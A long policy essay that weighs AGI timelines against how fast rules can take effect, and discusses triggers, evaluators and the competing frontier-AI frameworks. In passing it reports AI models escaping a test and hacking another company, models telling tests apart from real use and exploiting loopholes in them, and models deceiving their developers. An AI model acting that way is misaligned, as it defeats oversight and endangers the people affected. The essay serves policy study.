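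These inputs also reflect more doubt about AI progress than the evidence requires. The middle weights for a careful outsider give a 53% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, about four years from now, so the 31% fits someone considerably more doubtful.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI puts too much of the risk in the near future. Under that assumption, a median of two years means a 29% chance of AGI in the coming year, but Hassabis, who says two to three years, presumably gives the coming year very little chance. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same medians and a quarter of the weight on the leaders, the figure for a one-year rule drops from 11% to 4%, while the figure for a four-year rule drops only from 31% to 27%. The case for worrying about slow rules is therefore fairly robust, but a government that could bind companies within a year faces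 less risk than the table suggests.

The calculation also treats the lead time as known and unrelated to AI progress. Uncertainty about the lead time makes little difference, since an even chance of two or six years gives 30%, almost the same as a certain lead time of four years. A link to AI progress could matter more, because frightening incidents could make a legislature act faster, but richer AI companies could fight a bill harder.

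The formula also doesn't account for how late a rule is. A rule that becomes enforceable a month after AGI arrives is nearly as useful as one enforceable a month before, and far more useful than one enforceable only five years after.

### When preparing is worth its cost

Whether a 31% chance, or an 11% one, is high enough to act on depends on what is at stake. Let *C* be the cost of rules that turn out to be needless, and *B* the net benefit of being ready if AGI does arrive early. Preparing now gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* otherwise, so on average it pays if

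$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If the benefit of being ready is 20 times the harm done by needless rules, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5%. All three of the worked results (31%, 23% and 11%) are well above this threshold, and so is the pure sceptic's 17% for a four-year rule.

This works only if *p* is the chance that preparing makes the difference. Quick preparations, such as drafting a bill or training government testers, help if AGI arrives before an ordinary law could be in force, so the chance of that is a fair estimate of *p*. But a law that takes four years will be too late if AGI arrives in three, even if work starts today. Starting today rather than two years from now helps only if AGI arrives between four and six years from now.

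The chance of that is 9% if the leaders' forecast gets a quarter of the weight, 8% if it gets a tenth, and 7% if it gets none, all slightly above 5%. The weight makes little difference because most of the probability in the leaders' forecast falls on dates before the law could be ready. Somebody who fully believes the leaders should care less about laws that take four years than about measures that work within months.

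The values of *B* and *C* are much harder to agree on than *p*. The 20 is invented. With five instead, the break-even probability is 17%, with two it is 33%, and with one it is 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that first set out their view, that nobody can ground such numbers. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the deck. AI catastrophes have no comparable history and no precise model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of policies are just as uncertain, that it is sometimes unclear even whether a policy would help or harm, and that nobody can reliably measure the benefits society loses by restricting access to AI.

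The break-even probability also depends on moral values. Counting every future life that human extinction would prevent makes *B* so large that the break-even probability is practically zero. People who think the state should not license software will count the lost freedom as part of *C*, even if the licence costs companies nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view. They write that a liberal state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it is unclear how to value a breach of that principle.

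They are right that *B* and *C* can't be measured precisely. But a government that refuses to estimate them still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if *B* is small relative to *C*. It may help to use the rule to calculate how large *B* must be to justify acting. Readiness must be worth at least 2.2 times the cost of needless rules if the chance of being late is 31%, 3.4 times if it is 23%, and 8.3 times if it is 11%. A legislator can form an opinion on whether incident reports would be worth 2.2 times their cost without a theory of AI catastrophe.

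The criticism is more damaging where *B* might be negative, because no probability of AGI can justify a rule that would make its arrival more dangerous.

### Wrong rules and no rules

Hassabis made that kind of argument to the Wall Street Journal in October 2026. Kanchwala quotes him as saying "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". In 程's fuller account, he said that regulating something before people fully understand it would almost inevitably produce the wrong rules.

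Suppose a good rule brings a benefit of 20 when AGI arrives and a wrong one causes a loss of 10. If half of early rules are wrong, the average benefit is 5, and with *C* at 1 the break-even probability is 17%. If two-thirds are wrong, the average benefit is zero and acting early is never worthwhile. On these figures, how often early rules are wrong matters more than whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2034.

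Early rules can go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" puts the same burden on software that reads scanned forms as on software that makes the decisions. A law that recognizes only two categories, decisions made with a human and decisions made without one, can discourage new ways of supervising AI that fall in between. The EU has already had to postpone its duties for high-risk uses. Such mistakes waste money and delay useful products, but they don't make powerful AI more dangerous, so 10 is too high a figure for the damage they do.

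Some policy mistakes could make AI more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is nonproliferation, or limiting how many organizations can obtain powerful AI. This could leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness could expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. An official test that misses the real danger could also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have been careful. Hassabis's warning is a much stronger argument against licensing and compulsory approval than against reporting requirements.

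Hassabis probably did not mean it as a case for doing nothing, either. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan he had published three months earlier. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be released in the United States. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026, and warned that within 18 months openly available models could have dangerous abilities that no government could control.

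Hassabis seems to object mainly to a legislature making the tests binding before experts have tried them. In June he had asked for "fleet-footed" regulation, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* adds that the rules would exempt academic models and start-ups' models that are not at the frontier. That would limit the damage if the rules were wrong. The article also reports that he gives uncertainty as a reason to build safeguards now. Kanchwala notes that Hassabis had just warned an audience in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. Hassabis has an interest in the outcome, since an industry-funded body might be gentler on Google than a government agency, but that doesn't make trying the tests first a bad idea.

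His comparison with "no regulation" is less convincing. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed that a government without an AI statute may still act, and Hassabis himself called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". If a government will improvise once it is alarmed, the realistic alternative to an imperfect early rule is a hurried one that is also imperfect. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes this argument about proposals to slow AI development. He expects governments to attempt a slowdown eventually, and to use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, also rejects waiting, and the headline of Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) gives his view of regulation as "the sooner, the better".

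Hurried rules are not always worse, as the 2008 bank rescue showed, but Congress then had the Treasury's earlier preparation to build on.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that the date of AGI is the wrong deadline. A new AI method has to become a usable product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to change how they work before it has much effect. Each of these steps can happen only so fast. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains depended on redesigning whole factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

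The lag is even longer in safety-critical work. The authors describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which hospital staff already knew. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, so AI spreads slowly there even when models improve quickly.

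The *Guide* predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a record test score doesn't refute it. It argues that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that governments therefore have many chances to step in.

If they are right, the lateness calculation should include the delay between AGI's arrival and the harm that a rule addresses. If that delay is two years, a rule that takes four years is late only when AGI arrives within two years. With a quarter of the weight on the leaders' predictions, the chance that the rule is late then falls from 31% to 19%. With a delay of four years or more, it falls to zero. A delay of several years is quite plausible for the loss of office jobs. Altman made a similar point when he blamed the economy's inertia for his own wrong prediction about software businesses.

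But slow adoption doesn't delay every harm. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. Their separate argument about misuse is that defenders can use the same abilities and that societies can make themselves harder to damage. That may be true, but slow adoption still gives no extra time for rules on hacking or biological weapons. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably close to right about the labour market in 2035 but doubts that this makes the technology normal.

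Later events have also counted against the claim that risks come from deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI models that no customer had adopted escaped a test and hacked another company. A developer that uses AI to speed up its own research also skips most of the slow steps of adoption, since it is both the maker and the first user. Slow adoption therefore delays economic harms the most and the dangers that frontier bills address the least.

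### What the sceptics would do now

Despite this disagreement, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act. They recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They sort these policies into four groups and regard three as "no regret", meaning worth having whatever happens to AI. The "no regret" policies include early-warning systems, reports of failures, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.

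That list overlaps heavily with what California and New York have enacted and with parts of the FRONTIER Act. For these measures *C* is close to zero, or negative if they are useful without AGI, so the break-even probability is also close to zero. People whose AGI forecasts differ by decades can support the same reporting bill. The *Guide* considers such common ground more important than agreement about the future, and warns that if governments can't manage the easy measures, the radical ones have little chance of succeeding.

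In the fourth group, Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition between developers, open release of models, and several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to adopt them cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hardest with open release, because nobody can recall a released model. A government that gives the lab leaders' predictions a quarter of the weight can fund early-warning systems without hesitation, but it has to choose whether to allow the open release of the most capable models.

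Kapoor and Narayanan also think rules have the greatest drawbacks when they are extraordinary. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet shown, burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They warned that governments that neglect resilience would be forced into such measures. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. The department acted before any reported attack, restricted a company because of what its users might do, and skipped the usual review by other departments. This supports their warning and is also a strong reason to pass ordinary rules early.

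They doubt that stricter controls would work anyway. Nuclear controls have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they work partly because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival states can match the best models within months. If so, a national licensing rule brings only a few months of safety, and *B* is much smaller than the rule's supporters think. But a few months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix security holes. They accept that testing before release could give defenders this time.

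### If AGI is a decade away

The right policy also depends on when AGI arrives. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted AGI by 2027, by arguing that even a delay "changes the policy prescription". A government that expects AGI in three years may feel justified in nationalizing laboratories, restricting foreign researchers or banning certain large models. If it has a decade, those steps are unnecessary and could stifle the research and international cooperation that would make AI safer.

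The break-even rule supports his view of drastic measures. If nationalizing laboratories did half as much harm when needless as it did good when needed, it would be worth doing only if the probability of needing it were above 33%. The listener who gives the leaders a quarter of the weight gets 31%, just below that threshold, and should decline. Someone who fully believed the leaders would get 75% and go ahead. The listener at 31% should still pay for testers and a drafted bill, which are worth funding at any probability above 5% if being ready is worth 20 times their cost.

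Kannegieter's argument works best when the date is known. A government that needed four years to prepare and knew AGI would arrive in 2037 could safely start in 2033. A government that thinks 2037 is the middle of a wide range can't wait that long, because it would be ready too late in nearly half of the possible futures. Kannegieter also wrote that a later date gives researchers and policymakers time to prepare more effectively, so he was not recommending inaction.

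More time only helps if governments use it. In the two years since his article, Congress has not passed a binding safety law for frontier developers. Another decade might produce one, but there is little evidence so far that legislators prepare because they have more time.

### Attention to present harms

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, thinks talk of AGI is itself doing damage. It argues that the promise of AGI makes the industry's path look inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. The same promise keeps investors paying for larger models. The institute says warnings about existential risk can have a similar effect, because they present flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

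In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport reaches a similar conclusion from the record of failed predictions. His example is an op-ed by the educator Sal Khan, who expected AI to displace workers on a huge scale. Khan's evidence included a remark from someone who said AI agents could replace 80% of the staff in their call centre. Newport responds "says who?" and would rather focus on the effects of technologies that already exist.

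Some of this is hard to dispute. Legislatures have limited time, and if a bill on AGI takes the committee slot of a bill on AI in hiring, the loss of the hiring bill is part of *C*. People have also used promises of AGI to defend things that have little to do with safety. AI Now cites the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people were not organized to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, AI offers a better chance of a solution than cutting emissions does.

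AI Now's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars trying to advance AI broadly, partly for fear of Japanese competition, and the programme failed even on its own terms. This is stronger evidence against subsidies than against safety rules. But it suggests that, to be consistent, a government that discounts lab leaders' predicted dates when deciding whether to regulate them should discount those dates equally when the leaders ask for cheap electricity, public money or exemption from state laws.

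There is less evidence that attention to AGI stops governments from dealing with present harms. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the EU's Omnibus added a ban on sexual deepfake tools. The Omnibus also postponed the rules on hiring and credit scoring. That delay is more consistent with AI Now's complaint, but pressure to deregulate explains it at least as well as a preoccupation with AGI does.

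Many measures help with both catastrophic risks and ordinary failures. Incident reports can reveal a faulty product as well as a model escaping its developer's control, and government testers who understand AI are useful in either case. But an audit for catastrophic risk will not help a person whom a faulty program has rejected for a job. A government that takes AI Now seriously should consider that person's interests when it sets priorities, but it should not ignore a 31% chance.

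### The value of waiting

A government can also wait because it expects to know more later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." It is largest when a decision is hard to reverse and good evidence is coming.

New information has value only if it could change the decision. In the best case for waiting, the government would learn for certain in a year whether the leaders or the sceptic had the right forecast. The four-year chance of lateness is 75% if the leaders are right and 17% if the sceptic is right. Both exceed 5%, so preparations with a break-even probability of 5% should go ahead either way. Waiting would therefore not change the decision, and it would risk AGI arriving in the meantime, a chance of 11% in the constant-chance example and 4% if the yearly chance starts at zero and rises.

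The answer can change the decision only if the break-even probability lies between 17% and 75%, which means that being ready is worth between about a third and five times the cost of needless rules. A compulsory licence for every frontier model might well fall in that range. If readiness through licensing is worth twice that cost, imposing licences now would lose about 6% of *C* on average, while waiting a year and imposing them only if the leaders had turned out to be right would gain about 22% of *C*. Waiting can therefore be the better choice when a measure is expensive, even for somebody who takes AGI seriously.

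Real governments won't get such a clear answer, and they will learn little from the passing of time alone. If two years go by without AGI, a listener who gave the leaders' predictions a quarter of the weight should lower that to about 15%, and the chance of AGI within the following four years falls only from 31% to 26%. Better measurements, if someone collects them, could shift opinion much faster in either direction.

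Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They recommend funding research on how attackers actually use AI, monitoring its use and failures, and telling researchers what kinds of evidence would help policymakers. They point out that the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which cover failures selectively. Some of the monitoring they want may need legislation.

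METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic depended on the company's consent, since no law obliged it to admit METR. A government that delays licensing until it knows more can require companies to disclose such evidence in the meantime. Otherwise, in 2028 it will know little more than what the companies have chosen to publish.

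## Rules designed for an uncertain arrival date

If AGI could arrive in 2028 or in 2046, a government needs rules it won't regret in either case. Some measures impose so little burden that it can adopt them now. It can also write other powers into law that take effect only after a measured event. A few measures are so burdensome that only strong evidence of a short timeline would justify them.

### Cheap measures that help on any timeline

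Legislators can take the low-burden measures from existing laws. CSIS compared state and foreign laws on frontier AI and found the same four kinds of measure recurring. The enacted versions mostly match what companies already do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, and the framework that Anthropic (2026) published eight days later both call for public safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Both companies would have to obey these rules, so their support suggests that compliance would be only a small burden for them.

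Public safety plans and test results help a legislature notice a problem sooner, and its staff can copy the format when they draft a stricter rule. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's proposal and considers transparency the part that Congress could set up fastest, because companies and California already have templates. Khan worries that companies would decide what to redact, and that the yearly audit OpenAI proposes would check only whether a company had followed its own plan. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would address part of this problem by requiring developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

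Incident reports also help governments notice dangers if the law defines an incident well. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the escape of its models in July 2026. Read literally, Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions could both have excluded the escape. Anthropic's counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied. OpenAI's covers incidents "involving deployed models", and no customer had adopted the models that escaped.

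Agreeing on a definition can take years. Khan points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Congress could avoid that delay by listing a few incidents in the statute and letting an agency add to the list.

Whistleblowers can reveal a danger before any report is due. Khan considers protecting them one of the easiest parts to legislate, since Congress could copy much of it from financial law. But OpenAI's version protects people who report "severe risks" without defining the term, so employees couldn't be sure before speaking that they would be protected.

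Having technical staff shortens almost every later stage. In the typical case for a bill introduced in January 2027, the agency spends five months hiring people and drafting a proposal, during which AI time horizons grow 2.6-fold at the current rate. OpenAI wants the government's testing institute, which it calls CAISI, to have the fast hiring powers that Congress gave the CHIPS semiconductor programme. Khan replies that these powers speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap with industry. Many recruits would also come from the companies they would test, and OpenAI's proposal contains no rules on conflicts of interest.

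### Powers to prepare and measures to hold back

A standby power saves the most time if Congress enacts it before anyone needs it, because passage takes 18 months in the same typical case. The FRONTIER Act sets no delay for the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model, so the Secretary could use it on the day the president signed the act, without waiting for an agency to write rules.

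Compulsory licences for every frontier model, government control of laboratories and limits on training have much greater downsides if AGI turns out to be far away. Amodei compares today's AI to aircraft, which need testing, but thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would call for harsher rules. He wants to prepare for a faster response without acting before the evidence supports it. A legislature could go a little further with little downside by drafting the harsher rules now, since a draft has no legal force.

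### How a trigger works

A trigger brings a stricter duty or power into force without a new law when a measurable event occurs. American unemployment insurance has had one since 1970. When a state's insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years, unemployed workers there can get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits. After the 2008 financial crisis, states where unemployment was high but no longer rising began to fail the second condition, so in 2010 Congress had to let them compare their rates with an earlier year.

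AI companies make voluntary if-then commitments, which are promises to add stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and these frameworks typically contain such commitments. The company usually measures the model's abilities itself, decides whether the model has reached the stated level, and can rewrite the promise. A statute could remove the company's control over all three.

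Suppose a law required outside testing before release once any model reached a certain time horizon. Someone would have to keep measuring time horizons, which is becoming more difficult. METR warned in January 2026 that its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do, and by November Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Once a model passes nearly every task, the tests can't show how far above the threshold it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a low score may not mean low ability. It would be safer for the law to name the ability and let an agency replace the test.

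An official or evaluator then has to certify that a model has reached the threshold, and the evidence will often be ambiguous. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research in July, but a court would have trouble enforcing a law on a finding that uncertain. The law therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. One option is to treat the threshold as crossed unless tests can rule it out. Several companies did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

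The choice of certifier is also in dispute. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian body, to oversee frontier safety, whereas the June executive order assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency. The NSA knows far more about hacking than CAISI does, but a classified test makes a poor trigger because a developer can't easily prepare for it or challenge the result.

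Certification should trigger a specific duty with a deadline, such as an outside test before the next release, and the developer should be able to appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders, a licensed evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who can suspend the model provisionally, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended after that, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but it stays in force unless the court suspends it.

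### How early a trigger must fire

An emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, so the government can wait until the danger is close. A duty that takes a year to apply has to start a year before the danger. If *D* is the time horizon at which the danger begins, *L* is the remaining lead time and *d* is the doubling time, the latest safe threshold is

$$h = D \times 2^{-L/d}$$

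If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a rule that takes 12 months to apply must be triggered 3.3 doublings before the horizon reaches a dangerous length, when it is only a tenth of that length. For illustration, the table sets the dangerous length at 2,000 hours, meaning that models can complete tasks that take a person a working year.

| Remaining lead time | Threshold if horizons double every 3.6 months | Threshold if they double every 7 months |
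|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,650 hours | 1,810 hours |
| 6 months | 630 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 12 months | 200 hours | 610 hours |
| 24 months | 20 hours | 190 hours |

Public models are already at up to 27 hours and, at the current rate, would reach 2,000 hours around October 2028. For a duty to bind companies by then, it should already have been triggered if it takes two years to apply, or would need to be triggered around October 2027 if it takes 12 months.

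The measured horizons could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler found that they might be too short by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for an error that large would mean lowering the 12-month threshold from 200 hours to about 86. If the measurements were accurate, the duty would then begin about four months sooner than necessary.

The remaining lead time, *L*, includes every delay between a model gaining an ability and a company having to act on it, including the time evaluators need for testing. Developers often keep a model internal for months before releasing it, so a trigger that counts only public models can take effect months late. The trigger should count internal models too.

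Low thresholds will sometimes cause false alarms, because progress may stall after a threshold is crossed. A law can limit the cost by using two thresholds. Crossing the lower one triggers work that is slow but inexpensive, such as licensing evaluators and writing a testing standard. Crossing the higher one triggers the expensive duty, which can apply within a month because the preparation is already done. Even after allowing for the measurement error, the higher threshold could be about 700 hours, three and a half times the 200 hours in the table for a 12-month rule.

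### Adaptation buffers

Some dangers begin only after an ability has spread beyond the leading companies. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She reasons that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

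For these dangers, a trigger can fire later. If a rule takes 12 months to take effect and the buffer is also 12 months, the trigger can fire when a leading model first shows the dangerous ability. If the buffer is only six months, the trigger must fire six months earlier, when the leading model is at about a third of the dangerous level.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of models with dangerous abilities and by improving forecasts so that defenders have earlier warning. Such forecasts can come partly from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner opposes trying to permanently stop these abilities from spreading, because as the required computing power falls, governments would have to watch more and more people and would still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government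 Intervention* similarly calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

The buffer helps only if people use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society must build its capacity to adapt, because changing what AI can do is not enough. Anthropic's framework recommends many ways to build that capacity, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling reusable respirators, and paying the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each in under a week.

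Anthropic notes that some of these defences take years to build and can't be set up in a crisis. That is longer than any likely buffer, so a government that waits for a trigger will start too late. The defences are expensive, but many would be worth buying even if AGI were 20 years away, because respirators also help in a natural pandemic and better software repairs also stop ordinary criminals.

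Toner admits that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Toner is much less hopeful about loss of control. A system that escapes from its developer is dangerous before anyone else has a copy, so there is no buffer, and the trigger must fire a full lead time before the danger arises.

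### Why compute thresholds wore out

Legislators chose computing power as their first trigger for good reasons. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, a regulator can check the records, and in 2023 more training usually meant a more capable model. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6NT$$

where *C* is the number of operations used in training, *N* is the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and *T* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

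The formula leaves out the computing done when people use the model. Producing one token takes about 2*N* operations, so the same model needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a reply of 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it needs a thousand times as many and may solve much harder problems, yet its training total doesn't change. Adding these operations to the count would barely help, because that single long answer uses one fifty-millionth of 10²⁶.

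The FRONTIER Act's threshold does not count computing at the time of use, and it could also become too high as models need less computing power for the same abilities. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a new model with that ability could fall outside the law. The bill requires the agency to set the threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, but allows the agency only to raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

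Anthropic's framework starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, and would have an agency review the criteria every year. It would cover only companies with $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, which would exempt small companies, including any with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

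Rules can still use compute to decide which developers have to run tests, since a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary test. Heavier duties should depend on the test results.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. OpenAI proposes mandatory government tests but would leave every release decision to the developer.

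| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tester | A qualified independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews |
| When outside testing starts | Within six months of enactment | For CAISI's tests, once it has enough expertise and capacity |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, with several options for how to limit it | None |
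| If the testing isn't finished | The agency could block the developer's further releases | The developer may release without penalty |
| State laws | Preempted only if the federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Preempted where they cover the same frontier risks |

OpenAI's compulsory test would start only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". There is no date for this, no way to measure it and no one required to certify it, so the duty might never begin. Khan adds that the test would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because a developer can go ahead with a release if CAISI misses its deadline. Companies would then benefit from keeping CAISI underfunded. If a missed deadline delayed the release instead, they would have a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget, but a hostile or neglected agency could hold up products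 indefinitely. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which seems a sensible compromise.

Anthropic's framework ties the evaluator's published review to the developer's risk report, which is due every six months, and leaves the developer to assess new models in between. That is a long gap, because time horizons more than triple in six months at the current rate. The FRONTIER Act would be quicker, giving an evaluator seven days to file a new report after deciding that its earlier approval was no longer valid.

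OpenAI has a reasonable case against giving one official the power to block a product, particularly while the tests are immature. Khan accepts that disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but points out that suing a developer can't undo a catastrophe. Congress could combine the two proposals. CAISI would begin compulsory testing on a fixed date and automatically gain the power to block products only once models crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's framework would allow a similar approach, in which governments start with lighter rules and revisit them as models improve.

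### Evaluators who don't exist yet

Khan's broadest criticism is that OpenAI's plan lists duties that can only be carried out in sequence. Audits need certified auditors, auditors need standards, and standards need agreed ways to measure loss of control and self-improving AI, which do not yet exist. Khan expects this work to take years, and preempting state laws before it is done would leave the same kind of gap that the FRONTIER Act risks. Khan had not yet reviewed Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

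The shortage of people may be easier to solve than the shortage of methods. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. METR's review of automated research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. At that pace, assessing all five developers twice a year would take 110 team-weeks, or a little over two teams, and covering four kinds of risk would take about nine teams. If each team had ten people who cost $500,000 a year each, the total would be $45 million a year. Khan says the House draft of June 2026 implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. This estimate is very rough, and some risks would take longer to assess than others, but it supports Khan's suggestion that government staff could test five companies without creating a private industry to do it.

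Congress has so far preferred private evaluators. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft already had CAISI's director license and oversee them, and the FRONTIER Act gives that role to a new Commerce Department official. Licensing lets the government use expertise it can't hire. An evaluator would also lose its licence under the bill if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is useful because tests in this field become outdated within a year.

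Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, so they might look for lenient ones. Anthropic proposes rating evaluators publicly and, in high-stakes cases, assigning highly rated ones at random. Disclosure matters as much as independence. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment protected information that could help its competitors, but readers cannot check whether this is true. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new official would review disputed redactions within 30 days.

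Aviation regulators have also relied on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Certification took about five years and missed the fault behind two crashes that killed 346 people within five months. The FAA grounded the type three days after the second crash, so officials could stop flights quickly once they chose to. But a five-year certification process would be far too slow for AI models, which companies replace every few months.

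### Who should hold these powers

An agency can update the rules faster than Congress can. The FRONTIER Act would have the agency set minimum requirements for safety plans and review them every year. Khan warns that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. OpenAI would have CAISI develop its measure of self-improving AI with frontier developers, using data the developers supply. Whoever designs that measure partly decides which models count as dangerous, whatever the statute says. Public comment and outside checks on the method would help, but they would add months.

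Congress also has weaker control over delegated rules than the European Parliament, which can block a delegated act by itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an agency's decision on its own. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, and the president can veto it. Since 2022 the court has required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. A trigger that specifies which AI ability activates it, who certifies that ability and what duty follows is therefore more democratic than a general power to keep AI safe, and more likely to survive a lawsuit.

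An expiry date is another common safeguard, but it can fail in two ways. Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025 despite support from both parties, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. Setting a fixed expiry date for an AI law also requires guessing when AGI will arrive. If a law passed in January 2027 expired after five years, the middle weights give a 43% chance that it would end before AGI arrived. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but each emergency order does, so officials must keep justifying any order they want to continue. A compulsory review by Congress every two years would keep the law under scrutiny without letting it lapse by accident.

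*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the more basic objection that the public should deliberate about risk thresholds, which state how much harm a society will tolerate. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that judgement to private evaluators, who must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The bill also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits if they get it wrong. Experts can estimate the probability of such an incident, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a useful product. Congress should set that limit itself, even if only roughly.

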